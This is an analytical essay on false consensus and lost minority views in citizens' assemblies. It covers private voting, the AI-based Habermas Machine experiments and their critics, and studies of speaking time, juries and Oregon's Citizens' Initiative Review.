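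The Danish Council of Ethics, an expert committee established in 1987, handled disagreement more openly. Parliament expected it to give consensus-based advice, but its members often could not agree, and many of their recommendations set out where they differed. The council failed to meet its goal of consensus, but it avoided false consensus. Hiding the differences might not have gained it much influence, since policymakers usually disregarded even the recommendations its members agreed on. Horst and Irwin likewise found very few cases in which a consensus conference's recommendations went directly into public policy.

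### What private answers protect, and what they cost

Secret ballots and confidential questionnaires help prevent false consensus by letting members disagree without social consequences. A member who votes in private doesn't have to disappoint her table, prolong the meeting or contradict someone she has come to like. Private voting also prevents a cascade, in which people raise their hands because they saw the first few others do so, but only if it begins early enough. If a secret ballot comes after three shows of hands, members already know what the majority wants.

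Private voting lacks some of the benefits of writing a joint text. Voters don't have to explain themselves, so a ballot records how many people supported a proposal but not why. People who know they will only vote have less need to understand one another or to look for a solution that suits both sides, and the Finnish ballot groups did learn less. Voting privately also doesn't fix faulty wording, since members can approve a vague sentence by ballot as easily as they can sign one.

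Assemblies can get the benefit of drafting together and still vote in private on the result, as Ireland's biodiversity assembly did for some of its recommendations.

### A test for false consensus

Asking each member two questions in private will expose most false consensus. The first is whether they would vote for a specific proposal that a reasonable reader would take the reported agreement to support. The second is what members still dispute. The consensus is false if clearly fewer members support the proposal in private than the report implies, or if many members name a serious dispute that the report leaves out.

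Suppose an assembly of 100 people reports a consensus that cars should have less space in the city centre. In private, 96 members endorse that statement, but only 54 would remove half the parking spaces, and 38 say the assembly never settled what would happen to disabled drivers. The statement is accurate, but a report that cited it as the assembly's support for removing the parking would fail on both questions. A report that included all three figures would pass.

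Whoever chooses the proposal could make any consensus fail by choosing an extreme one, so members should help choose it or vote on both a mild and a strict version. Organisers should hold the vote before anyone announces how the group is leaning. Asking members again some weeks later would catch agreement that came from fatigue. The Finnish researchers sent their 135 participants another questionnaire three months after the discussion, and 115 returned it. People may also have changed their minds by then because of something they read in the meantime, so it is best to compare their later answers with those of a control group.

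Few assemblies have collected enough evidence to show how far their members agreed. The French climate convention voted on its measures in blocks, so the results don't show whether members agreed on any single measure. The Irish biodiversity assembly adopted 73 recommendations without a formal vote. Nearly all members may have supported them, but adding even ten of them to the assembly's secret ballot would have given some idea of whether "consensus" meant 95 per cent of members or 60.

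## AI-written group statements: the Habermas Machine

Ireland's biodiversity assembly relied on its chair, its secretariat and an extra meeting to find wording that members would accept. The Habermas Machine does this drafting with two language models. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom between January and August 2023, and reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Science, 2024). They named it after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. They built both models from Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far weaker than current ones.

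### From private opinions to a group statement

A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. They spend about 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member first writes a short paragraph in private, giving a position and reasons for it. The larger model reads all the paragraphs and writes 16 candidate statements. The smaller one, called the reward model, uses each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the statements. The system then holds an election with the predicted rankings as ballots and keeps the winning statement. It repeats this process several times to produce a shortlist.

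Members rate and rank the shortlisted statements, and a second election uses their actual rankings to pick a winner. Each member then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The larger model drafts new candidates from the opinions, the critiques and the winning statement, and the two elections run again. Finally, members say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one, knowing that an algorithm wrote both.

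The developers trained the larger model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the reward model on participants' rankings. The reward model gives each statement a score for each person. If two statements have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁)). If the first statement scores one point higher, the predicted probability is therefore about 73 per cent.

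Members can choose only among statements that have won a simulated election. If the reward model wrongly predicts a member's preferences from their paragraph, the statement they would have liked best may not reach the shortlist. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that such mistakes may be more common for people who write in non-standard English or find it hard to put their views into words. They suggest showing members their predicted rankings and letting them correct errors.

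### Which statements win

Suppose statement A says the voting age should drop to 16, and statement B says it should stay at 18. Statement C says that young people deserve a greater say and that any change needs careful thought. Five members rank them as follows.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | C | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 1 | C | A | B |

Three of the five prefer C to A, and three prefer C to B. The machine counts ballots by the Schulze method, which always picks the statement that beats every other head to head, if there is one. C therefore becomes the group statement, although only one person ranked it first and it doesn't answer the question. Under the count that Ireland's drugs assembly used, C would have been eliminated first and A would have won by 3 to 2.

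If the fifth member also ranks A first, C second and B third, A beats both rivals by 3 to 2, and the majority's statement wins even though nobody ranks C last. A vague statement is therefore most likely to win when no clear position has a majority. A precise compromise, such as lowering the age for local elections only, could win in the same way, because the count uses only the rankings and not the content of the statements.

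The Schulze method also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters when one model writes all 16. But it can only select from those 16. According to the 2026 paper, the developers did nothing to make the candidates represent the range of opinion, beyond preventing exact duplicates.

An earlier version of the system chose statements differently. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, predicted how strongly each member would agree with a statement and combined the predictions with a social welfare function, a formula for the good of a whole group. If the predicted levels of agreement are *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the group's score is

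*W* = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α))/*n*]^(1/(1−α)),

where α sets how much weight to give the least satisfied members. With α = 0 the score is the ordinary average, and as α grows it approaches the lowest individual figure. Suppose four members would give a statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth would give it 1, while all five would give a blander statement 5. The average favours the divisive statement, by 5.8 to 5, but a very high α favours the bland one, by 5 to 1.

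In practice, changing α made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest agreement that participants reported, possibly because the candidate statements were too similar for the formula to matter. The researchers also generated statements after secretly leaving out some members' opinions. Those members were more likely to dissent, which suggests that the system was responding to what particular people had written and not just producing text that would please anyone.

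The later system replaced the formula with an election partly because the formula assumes that one person's strength of feeling can be compared with another's. The formula could also reward people for exaggerating. An election based on rankings reduces the benefit of exaggerating but does not remove it. The 2026 paper warns that participants might learn to change the result by misstating their opinions, and calls for more research on this.

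### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as mediator. The mediators received brief training and could earn a generous bonus for each statement that the group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements, even after the researchers adjusted for length (the machine's averaged 126 words and the mediators' 105).

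A separate panel of 155 people judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. According to the paper's summary, outside judges also rated them higher for perceived fairness. In the detailed results, however, the panel's ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The panel did think the machine's statements were less likely to express the writer's own opinion.

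The experiment shows that the machine can write a slightly more popular first draft than a briefly trained member of the public. Neither the machine nor the human mediators received critiques in this experiment. An assembly's secretariat can revise a draft in response to members' criticism, so the comparison leaves out much of what makes human drafting work.

In other experiments, participants preferred the machine's revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. People may like a text more after working on it, so the researchers ran another experiment to test for this effect. All 245 participants wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked the statements that drew on critiques higher, which means that the critiques themselves improved the text.

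### Whether groups became less divided

Before and after each session, participants rated how far they agreed with a position on each question. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the shares on the two sides, so a 3–2 split scores 20 points and a 4–1 split scores 60. Across three sets of groups, average agreement rose by 6 to 9 points. In the first set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent, though members of these groups could still differ in how strongly they agreed or disagreed.

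Tessler and colleagues also tested whether reading other people's views was enough to cause the rise in agreement. They recruited another 372 people, who read and rated one another's opinions but received no group statement. Agreement among them did not change. The whole rise is therefore unlikely to come from reading others' opinions, or from the effect of repeating a questionnaire, which appeared in the Meta deliberative polls.

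The participants in this comparison never spoke to one another, although the paper describes it as an unmediated exchange of views. They could not ask what someone meant or answer an objection. The experiment therefore shows that the machine's procedure brings people's views closer together than reading a few paragraphs does. We don't know whether it does so more than an ordinary conversation, with or without a facilitator.

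The AI may not be essential to the procedure. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in rounds where members preferred the human mediator's statement. They suggest the cause may be private mediation in general, in which a mediator consults each person separately and then proposes a text.

### Majorities and minorities

About 77 per cent of rounds began with some disagreement. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent, so opinion moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

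The statements moved in the opposite direction, toward the minority. To measure this, the researchers converted each text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning and used these to place it on a line between a plain "no" and a plain "yes". They then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would produce each statement's position on the line. The minority's opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements, equal to the minority's average share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised statements. If the majority's opinions averaged +1 on the line and the minority's −1, this change would move the statement from 0.42 to 0.28.

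This is good evidence that dissenters' critiques affected the text, but weaker evidence that the text represented their views well, because a statement can be at the right point between yes and no and still omit the minority's main reason. The measure is also rough, since a text's place on the line explained only 41 per cent of the variation in how far the writers said they agreed with the position.

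So opinions moved towards the majority even as the text moved towards the minority. Some dissenters may have found the majority's position easier to accept once the statement acknowledged their concerns, and others may have given way when they realised they were outnumbered. Groups that saw more majority-leaning statements did not move significantly further towards the majority, so exposure alone probably doesn't explain the shift. In surveys, participants almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, which favours persuasion as the explanation. But people don't always notice pressure, particularly when it comes from a text presented as the whole group's view.

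### The virtual citizens' assembly

The researchers worked with the Sortition Foundation, an organisation experienced in running citizens' assemblies, to recruit a sample of 200 people that matched the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants took part online in three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023. Every group considered the same nine questions, and support for five positions rose.

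| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero carbon emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is strong for the shifts on prisons and asylum but marginal for the other three. Opinions on Brexit did not change. Opposition to free universal childcare rose from 33 to 41 per cent, but the change in people's ratings was not statistically significant.

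On asylum, a minority became a bare majority, so it matters whether the machine's statements were biased towards one side. To test this, Tessler and colleagues calculated the share of each group's statements that leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion, then checked whether groups with a higher share moved further towards agreement. The relationship was positive but not significant (0.11, standard error 0.07), and they concluded that bias in the AI had not caused the shifts.

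The test does not justify such a firm conclusion. With such a large standard error, it could have missed a moderate effect. It also compares only groups that used the same system, so it could not detect a push towards an easier asylum policy that was equally strong in all of them. It would also have missed a slant in the statements' reasons rather than in their positions. The facilitator-swap test, with human mediators or another AI system, would be more informative.

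The event was also hardly a citizens' assembly, since its members heard no expert evidence and spent only three hours on nine national questions. The machine does not check facts, so it can turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. The developers say they deliberately left the quality of information out of the original design. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues suggest adding an AI assistant that answers participants' questions from balanced material that people have checked beforehand, but they admit that it could also lead participants towards predetermined conclusions.

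### The objection to aiming at agreement

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Palomo Hernández argues that the machine's design makes agreement compulsory, because the procedure always ends with a winning statement and cannot end with people discovering that their positions are irreconcilable. He adds that the developers misread Habermas, who wants people to argue with an openness to agreement but does not require them to reach it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), another critic, Volpe, similarly objects that Habermas treats consensus as a precondition of proper discussion, not its goal.

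In *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, the essayist HennyGe Wichers objects that the designers built the system to move people towards agreement and then treated convergence as proof that deliberation had worked. This is only partly right. The developers trained the models to write statements that people would endorse, but that did not guarantee that opinions on the question itself would converge, and the experiments could have shown that they didn't. Her objection does apply to the choice of what to measure, because the agreement scale would have given no credit to a discussion that helped five people understand exactly why they disagreed.

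The developers answered in 2024 that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair record of a "settled disagreement" and base later proposals on it. In 2026 the developers defined common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it. On this account, the machine could report that a group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, and the group could discuss the disagreement next.

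The design allows such a statement, but it still has to win the election. Members would see a frank account of their disagreement only if the reward model predicted that they would rank it above texts that play the disagreement down. Organisers could partly solve this by adding to every shortlist a fixed statement that the group has not reached agreement. Fuerstein's objection to aiming at consensus would still apply, because the system chooses wording to win approval.

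Some of Palomo Hernández's other objections are easier to answer. He criticises how the experiments set their agenda. A language model generated the questions from examples the designers had written, and the designers removed any questions likely to provoke offensive comments. He concedes that this is not exactly part of the machine, and an assembly could supply its own questions. He also calls the method of combining preferences utilitarian, which fits the 2022 formula much better than the later election. His deeper objection is that both versions take people's preferences as given, whereas deliberation should help people decide what to prefer.

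In *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*, a letter to Science, Spang and Coeckelbergh object that giving everyone an equal vote can itself be unfair. On a question about prisons, for example, the machine gives the ranking of a parent whose son is in prison the same weight as that of someone with only a passing interest. Ordinary elections also weight votes equally, but in a face-to-face discussion the parent could explain what is at stake and perhaps change how the others vote. With the machine, the others see that explanation only if it is included in a statement.

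### Deliberation without conversation

Henrik Skaug Sætra, a philosopher of technology, doubts that the process is deliberation at all. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, he compares it to isolating people in pods where they talk only to the machine. He thinks people come to understand one another's values through the friction of disagreeing in person. The *Science* experiments measured agreement and endorsement but not whether participants came to trust or respect each other more. Sætra also worries that people who believe an AI-written statement is neutral will examine it less critically.

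The developers accept part of this. In 2024 they wrote that private mediation may lose nonverbal cues and the chance to form relationships. In 2026 they added that it also protects people from the wish to please others, which may make them more honest. They called it an open question whether a good proposal, or its long-term acceptance, requires trust and empathy. Participants in their surveys frequently said they had learned about other viewpoints, which partly answers Sætra, though learning what others think is different from being able to question them about it.

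An AI system can also help without replacing the conversation. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Some participants examined their views with a chatbot that asked questions without steering them, before deliberating with other people. The quality of their discussions, scored on a standard index, was 0.31 standard deviations higher than in groups without prior reflection, and 0.27 higher than in groups whose members had reflected without help. The benefit was greatest where members disagreed. The study did not compare this approach with the Habermas Machine, but the result weakens the case for giving up conversation to gain the benefits of private reflection.

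### Endorsing a statement and agreeing with it

The developers defend group statements by arguing that people may endorse one because they think the process was fair. If so, high endorsement in their results does not show that people agree with a statement's content. Sætra similarly asks whether the machine merely finds a linguistic compromise and leaves the underlying tension unresolved.

The Science experiments provide some of the evidence the false consensus test needs, because participants privately rated a definite position after the session. Of the first set of groups, 38.6 per cent were unanimous by then. In the other 61.4 per cent, at least one member was not on the same side as the others, but these groups also received group statements.

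Those statements may still have been accurate. If a group split 4–1, "most of us would lower the voting age" would be accurate, but "we would lower the voting age" would not. The paper does not report how many statements claimed more agreement than their groups had. Google DeepMind has published the project's human feedback data, so other researchers may be able to find out.

After each round, participants also chose the text that best expressed their current view. They chose the final group statement in 66.6 per cent of cases and their own original opinion in 33.3 per cent. This is a respectable result for a text shared by five people, but in a typical group, one or two members thought their own paragraph still described their view better.

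There is almost no evidence on the test's other question, what members still dispute. In their critiques, members said what they disliked about the first statement, but nobody asked them what they still disputed after the revision. An organiser could easily add that question and publish the answers beside the statement.

The Habermas Machine's forerunner could misrepresent a group's views. Bakker and colleagues print a randomly chosen statement it wrote on whether to lower speed limits, based on three people's opinions. One wanted lower limits to reduce pollution and deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced further. The third was mainly content with the existing limits. Although two of the three wanted some limits lowered, the model wrote, "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate." It then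 called for stricter enforcement and turned the argument about pollution into a reason to educate drivers.

Two of the three had asked for at least some limits to be lowered, so unless they changed their minds, the statement described an agreement that did not exist. This is a single example, and the later system would have let both of them object before the revision. But the statement reads as fair and sensible, and a council that saw it without the original opinions would have no reason to doubt it.

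### Use since the experiments

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. A newer model would not necessarily do better. In the 2024 study, the small reward model predicted people's preferences more accurately than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and more recent model that had no special training for the task. Current models are much stronger than either, but researchers would need to test them on the same task.

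The machine is also unproven in large groups. Tessler and colleagues warn in their 2026 paper that seeking endorsement from thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 virtual tables of ten, and grouping the tables into ten clusters of ten. The process would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster, and finally among the clusters. Participants could inspect the statements at every level, which would make errors easier to trace. However, each level would add a round of compromise, and any disagreement left out of a table's statement would be hidden from people at the higher levels.

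*Habermolt* (2026) points out that scale is also limited because people still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. Its solution is to delegate deliberation to AI representatives. That would save participants' time, but it would make it even more important to check privately what they themselves think.

The nearest thing to a field trial took place in July 2025, when climate negotiators from nine African countries met at a United Nations campus in Bonn. They used a tool from the startup ComplexChaos, which combines the Habermas Machine with ChatGPT, to generate questions and bring together their negotiating positions. Citing feedback after the session, the startup's founders report in the World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) that coordination time fell by 60 per cent and that 91 per cent of participants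 discovered something they would otherwise have missed. This feedback shows that negotiators found the tool useful, but not whether each country's delegates would have privately accepted what the tool presented as shared ground.

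## How minority views are lost in discussion, voting and reporting

The Habermas Machine's revised statements moved towards the minority's position but may still have left out the main reasons for it. Human organisers also lose minority views, often unintentionally, and this is suppression unless people heard the view and answered it.

A view can drop out of a deliberation without being suppressed. In August 2010 a panel of 24 randomly chosen Oregon voters examined Measure 73, a proposal for tougher minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers. Its advocates told the panel that every dollar spent on imprisonment saved the state four dollars, but gave no evidence. Critics later showed a chart that put the net saving at three cents. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues (2013), in *Did They Deliberate?*, report that the three panellists who still supported the measure considered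 using the four-dollar figure in their written case, but left it out because nobody had verified it and they remembered the rebuttal. If the figure had been left out because the panel ran out of time to discuss it, that would have been suppression, even though the figure was probably wrong.

A minority that makes its case, gets a response and loses the vote has lost fairly, but the report should still include its view. Minority views also disappear when the people who hold them are persuaded to change their minds, though to an observer this can look the same as giving up.

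Minority views are often suppressed where there is false consensus, but they can also be suppressed without it. For example, a report that an assembly voted 60 to 39 for a ban does not exaggerate the agreement, but if it gives only the majority's reasons, readers never learn why 39 people objected.

### Minority opinions and social minorities

A minority opinion is one that few people in the room hold, while a social minority is a group with fewer members or less power in society. The two do not always overlap. The three Oregon panellists who supported Measure 73 were a small minority of their panel, but the state's voters later passed it. A member of an ethnic minority may agree with everyone else about what to do. If that person says nothing, their position is still represented, but the group may miss a reason or an experience that nobody else could have offered.

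*Race, Voice, and Authority in Discussion Groups*, by Elder, Karpowitz and Mendelberg, analysed transcripts of 407 mock juries that met in Phoenix, Arizona, between 1999 and 2001. Each jury had six members, who tried to agree unanimously on how heavily to punish a company that had harmed somebody. Members wrote down their preferred punishment in private before the discussion, so the researchers could trace what happened to each preference. Participants of colour wanted punishments about $2 million heavier than other participants did.

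In the 147 juries where the researchers could match most of the speech to particular people, a white member spoke about 141 more words than a member of colour. Adding a second person of colour to a jury did not reliably narrow the gap. When a member's preference was close to the middle of the group's range, the others mentioned it about equally often whatever the member's race. They still discussed a white member's preference when it was far from the middle, but discussed an equally distant preference less when it came from a member of colour. This probably affected some verdicts, since about 60 per cent of juries chose the punishment members mentioned most, although a popular option would attract more mentions anyway.

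The same degree of dissent was therefore received differently depending on who expressed it. The researchers assigned people to juries at random, but they could not randomly assign race, so other differences between the participants may explain part of the gap. They also had to treat all participants of colour as one group, because 86 per cent of the sample was white.

### Sanders's case against deliberation

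The political scientist Lynn Sanders argued in *Against Deliberation* (1997) that unequal hearings are a general problem with deliberation. She started from the standard, accepted by most deliberative theorists, that participants should have equal influence except where their arguments differ in quality. At the very least, she wrote, participation isn't equal if some kinds of people routinely speak more than others (quoted in Myers and Mendelberg, *Political Deliberation*, 2013). She cited jury studies in which women, non-white jurors and poorer jurors spoke less, were more likely to be interrupted, and were almost never chosen as foreman.

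Sanders's next premise, in passages that Levine quotes from the article, is that some citizens are better than others at putting their arguments in rational terms and therefore appear to be deliberating already. Someone who tells a story or gets angry may have an equally good point but seem to be deliberating badly. According to Scudder (2015), Iris Marion Young similarly argues that a rule that admits only rational argument favours people who already have power, including white men, over groups that rely more on emotional speech or rhetoric.

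The last premise is the most troubling for facilitators. A listener who discounts a speaker because of her accent never gives the accent as a reason, so nobody can rebut it. In Sanders's words, "prejudice and privilege do not emerge in deliberative settings as bad reasons". She concluded that more deliberation in an unequal society is likely to reinforce the inequality. If she is right, some people's arguments may count for less even when a facilitator gives everyone equal time.

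Poama (2020), in *Waiving jury deliberation*, replies that the evidence on juries is too mixed to justify giving up on deliberation. In one experiment he cites, discussion reduced the influence of a defendant's unattractive appearance on the verdict. In another, appearance influenced jurors only after they had talked. A third found that discussion weakened the stereotypes jurors had brought with them but strengthened those that the trial itself had activated. Contrary to the strongest reading of Sanders, then, discussion can counter prejudice, but it does not do so reliably. These experiments concern prejudice against defendants, whereas her argument is mainly about how jurors treat one another. The Phoenix juries provide more direct evidence of that, and it supports her argument.

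### Speaking time under two voting rules

A group's decision rule can affect who speaks before anyone votes. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, tested this with 470 people in 94 groups of five, without moderators. Each group had to choose a principle for redistributing the money its members knew they would later earn by doing a task. The options included letting everyone keep what they earned, guaranteeing a minimum income and sharing everything equally. Groups also had to consider which principle would be most just for society at large. Discussions lasted 25 minutes on average and ended in a secret ballot.

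The researchers randomly varied the number of women in each five-person group from none to five, and rolled dice to determine whether the group would decide by majority or unanimity. They recorded each person on a separate audio track to measure speaking time. An equal share of that time would be 20 per cent.

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
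|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

Under majority rule, a woman alone among four men spoke for much less than an equal share of the time. Under unanimity she spoke for nearly 18 per cent of it, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. Karpowitz and colleagues suggest that people include a minority more when they need every vote. But unanimity also helped a man alone among four women, who spoke for 29 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent under majority rule. A rule that protects minorities can therefore increase the advantage of people who already have more status.

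Speaking time was closely related to perceived influence. After the discussion, each member privately named the group's most influential member. Where women were outnumbered, a woman received the most votes or tied for the most in 25 per cent of groups under unanimity and 13 per cent under majority rule. No woman who was alone in her group received the most votes under majority rule.

The individual figures in the table are less certain than the overall pattern, since each combination of gender mix and voting rule had only six to ten groups. The gap in majority-rule groups with three women went against the researchers' prediction that it would close as the number of women rose. All the participants were white, so the results may differ in more diverse groups. Requiring unanimity does not fully solve the problem, because people of colour still spoke less on the Phoenix juries, which needed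 unanimous verdicts.

The experiment measured the loss of speaking time more directly than the loss of opinions. Women's lower speaking time did not depend on whether the majority shared their preference, so the explanation can't be that others had already made their points. But a woman's position can still be heard when she speaks less, if a man argues for it. To find out whether a position disappeared, researchers have to follow it through the discussion, as Elder and colleagues did.

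### What moderated discussion changes

Results from moderated deliberative polls are more encouraging. In *Deliberation & the Challenge of Inequality*, Siu (2017) analysed five American polls, four held online by voice and one face to face, with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. Men and women did not differ significantly in speaking time, word count or number of statements. In the poll on health care and education, non-white participants spoke for 20 minutes on average and white participants for 13. In the other polls, differences by income, age and race were small or inconsistent.

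Siu also checked whether groups moved towards the initial opinions of their more privileged members. Groups moved towards men's average opinion 51.5 per cent of the time, towards that of people with higher incomes 52.6 per cent and towards that of white participants 48.4 per cent. These figures are close to chance. The figure for people with a university degree was 54.2 per cent, but it ranged from 44.8 to 71.4 per cent across the five polls, so educated members may have had more influence in at least one of them. People who talked more did not have a significantly greater effect on the rest of their group.

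These findings count against the claim that deliberation inevitably favours the privileged, but they do not show that minority opinions survived. A group could give men and women equal speaking time and still ignore the one person who opposed the popular plan. *Inequality is Always in the Room* adds that differences in power can grow even when the procedure appears to treat everyone equally. Myers and Mendelberg describe a better measure than speaking time, which is whether a piece of information has the same influence no matter who introduces it.

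Two differences could explain the contrast with the groups that Karpowitz and colleagues studied. The more obvious one is moderation, since moderators in the online polls could mute a speaker and move people up or down the queue. The other is that deliberative polls don't ask for a joint decision. Nobody has separated the two effects in these data. It would also be useful for other researchers to repeat the analysis, because Siu was deputy director of the Stanford centre that runs deliberative polls.

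Moderators made a difference in the two Oregon panels of 2010, on Measure 73 (sentencing) and medical marijuana, each of which ended in a joint text. Each panel had one outspoken member whom others sometimes found domineering, and the moderators helped restrain both by the end of the week. In most small-group sessions, every member spoke in turn before open discussion began. On the sentencing panel, 21 of the 24 members said on all five days that they had enough opportunity to speak.

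Even so, the structure of the week could exclude a minority's reasons. On the first evening the panellists chose the main issues under which they would organise everything they heard, and they could not add to the list later. One member of the sentencing panel complained that the panel had chosen the issues with little information and that some now seemed unimportant. If a few panellists came to regard another value as important on Wednesday, they had no place for it on Monday's list. Moderators could have prevented this by reopening the list halfway through the week.

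### Votes that hide dissent

A view that people still hold after the discussion may not show up in the votes, because organisers often require a minimum level of support before they put a proposal to a vote. At the French climate convention, an amendment needed 20 supporters out of about 150 citizens. Nineteen people, or about one in eight, could therefore share an objection without any vote recording it. The rule was a reasonable way to save time, but organisers who use one can still publish the amendments that failed to qualify, with the number of supporters for each.

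A threshold for adoption hides dissent in a different way. Suppose an assembly of 100 recommends every proposal that at least 75 members support. In a list of its recommendations, a proposal with 75 votes looks the same as one with 99, although 25 members opposed the first and only one opposed the second. A proposal with 74 votes doesn't appear at all, even though a large majority supported it. Publishing the votes on both adopted and rejected proposals solves the problem.

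Grouping proposals into a single vote can hide the dissent of nearly every member. Suppose 100 members vote on a block of ten measures, and a different nine members oppose each measure. Ninety members then object to something, but if each likes the other nine measures enough to accept the block, it passes unanimously and the record shows no opposition. An assembly can avoid this without separate votes on every minor detail by letting members mark the measures they would have rejected and publishing the totals.

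A secret ballot makes it easier to vote against the majority but does nothing about these problems, which arise from what members vote on and what organisers publish afterwards.

### Keeping dissent in the report

Minority views get left out of reports for ordinary reasons. The drafter has limited space, politicians want to know what the assembly recommends, and the notes contain more of the majority's reasons because more people gave them. Someone has to decide to include the minority's views as well.

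Publishing the vote count is the easiest remedy. It takes one line and shows exactly how large the minority was, but not what the minority thought, and people may vote against a proposal for opposite reasons. Of 20 members who reject a carbon tax, 12 may think it too harsh and eight too weak.

In a minority report, members who disagree with a recommendation explain why in their own words, and the organisers publish the text with the main report. This prevents anyone from softening the dissenters' position by paraphrasing it. The drawback, as Sanders would expect, is that some people find it easier than others to write persuasively. A lone dissenter may also prefer not to be identifiable. Staff can help with the drafting and leave out names, provided that the dissenters approve the final wording.

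An assembly can also include the minority's arguments in its own report, as France's citizens' convention on the end of life did. The convention had 184 members and met from December 2022 to April 2023. About three-quarters of those who voted favoured allowing some form of assisted dying, but the report set out the opposing members' arguments as well as the majority's. Both sides therefore appear in a document that the whole assembly has discussed, and readers are less likely to overlook the minority's views than if they were in an annex. But when the majority controls the final text, the minority depends on the majority's willingness to present those views fairly.

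The Citizens' Initiative Review, the process that Oregon's two panels were testing, combines several of these methods. Oregon's voters can decide proposed laws directly, and the review gives them a one-page statement on a measure before they vote. Each panel met for five days, with training on the first day and advocates and witnesses on the next three. At the end of the week it wrote "key findings", facts that more than half its members considered accurate and relevant. The members then divided into supporters and opponents, and each side wrote its own arguments. The state printed the statement, with the number of panellists who backed each claim, in the pamphlet it posts to every registered voter.

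The sentencing panel divided 21 to 3 against the measure, so three people wrote the case in favour. The whole panel then checked both sides' drafts for accuracy and clarity, but each side decided whether to accept the changes suggested to its own text. The opponents found a large statistical error in the supporters' draft, and the supporters corrected it. The marijuana panel, which divided 13 to 11 in favour, used the same format with a much larger minority.

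Knobloch and colleagues gave both panels an A for avoiding coercion, and found no inaccuracies in the statements. They observed the panels directly and surveyed members every day, collecting far more evidence than most assemblies do. One of the researchers had previously published proposals for similar processes, so he was not a complete outsider. But one panellist wrote that the conclusions on the last day were not worded strongly enough, "but I felt compelled to agree". The organisers had kept time that Friday for a press conference instead of allowing another hour or two for revision. A deadline can make somebody give up a point even when electronic voting is private and each side has its own section.

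### The risk of giving dissent too much

Protecting minority views can make them seem more common or more credible than they are. Suppose 95 members of an assembly support a flood barrier and five oppose it. If the report gives each side a page, each opponent gets 19 times as much space as each supporter, and a hurried reader may think the assembly was evenly divided. The danger is greatest when the disagreement is about facts. If the five opponents misunderstand how the barrier works, the report should not present their mistake as equal in credibility to the engineers' findings.

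Oregon's format is easier to defend than this example, because voters there had to choose between yes and no and needed the best case for each. If an assembly makes 159 recommendations, a full page of opposition to every one would make its report unreadable. The length of a minority's section should depend on how many distinct reasons the minority has, not on a rule that both sides get the same space. One good objection may need only a paragraph, whether five people hold it or 45. Stating the numbers beside the paragraph prevents most misunderstanding, and a fact check like Oregon's deals with false claims.

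When an assembly wants unanimity, a dissenter can also bargain by refusing to sign until the others weaken a sentence that 98 of them like. The others may give way because they are tired, and the published text then contains a concession that almost nobody wanted. This is an argument against unanimity rules and for minority reports. If the assembly can publish its recommendation and let the dissenter explain the objection separately, that person can no longer control the wording by refusing to sign.

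A guaranteed section could still encourage people to form factions to get one. Organisers might reasonably ask for a minimum number of supporters before printing a full statement, and give smaller groups a sentence or two. They should announce the number before members take sides, so nobody can set it just above the size of an inconvenient group.

### Whether a minority recognises itself in the record

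A record suppresses a minority view if the members who hold it cannot recognise their position and reasons in it, or if it does not state how many they were. Organisers can check for this by privately showing the draft report to the members who voted against a recommendation and asking whether it describes what they wanted, gives the reasons they consider most important, and states their number correctly. If 31 of 99 members opposed a scheme because it would close their local hospital, the sentence "some members had concerns about cost" would fail this test. "Thirty-one members voted against, mainly because the nearest hospital would then be an hour away" would probably pass.

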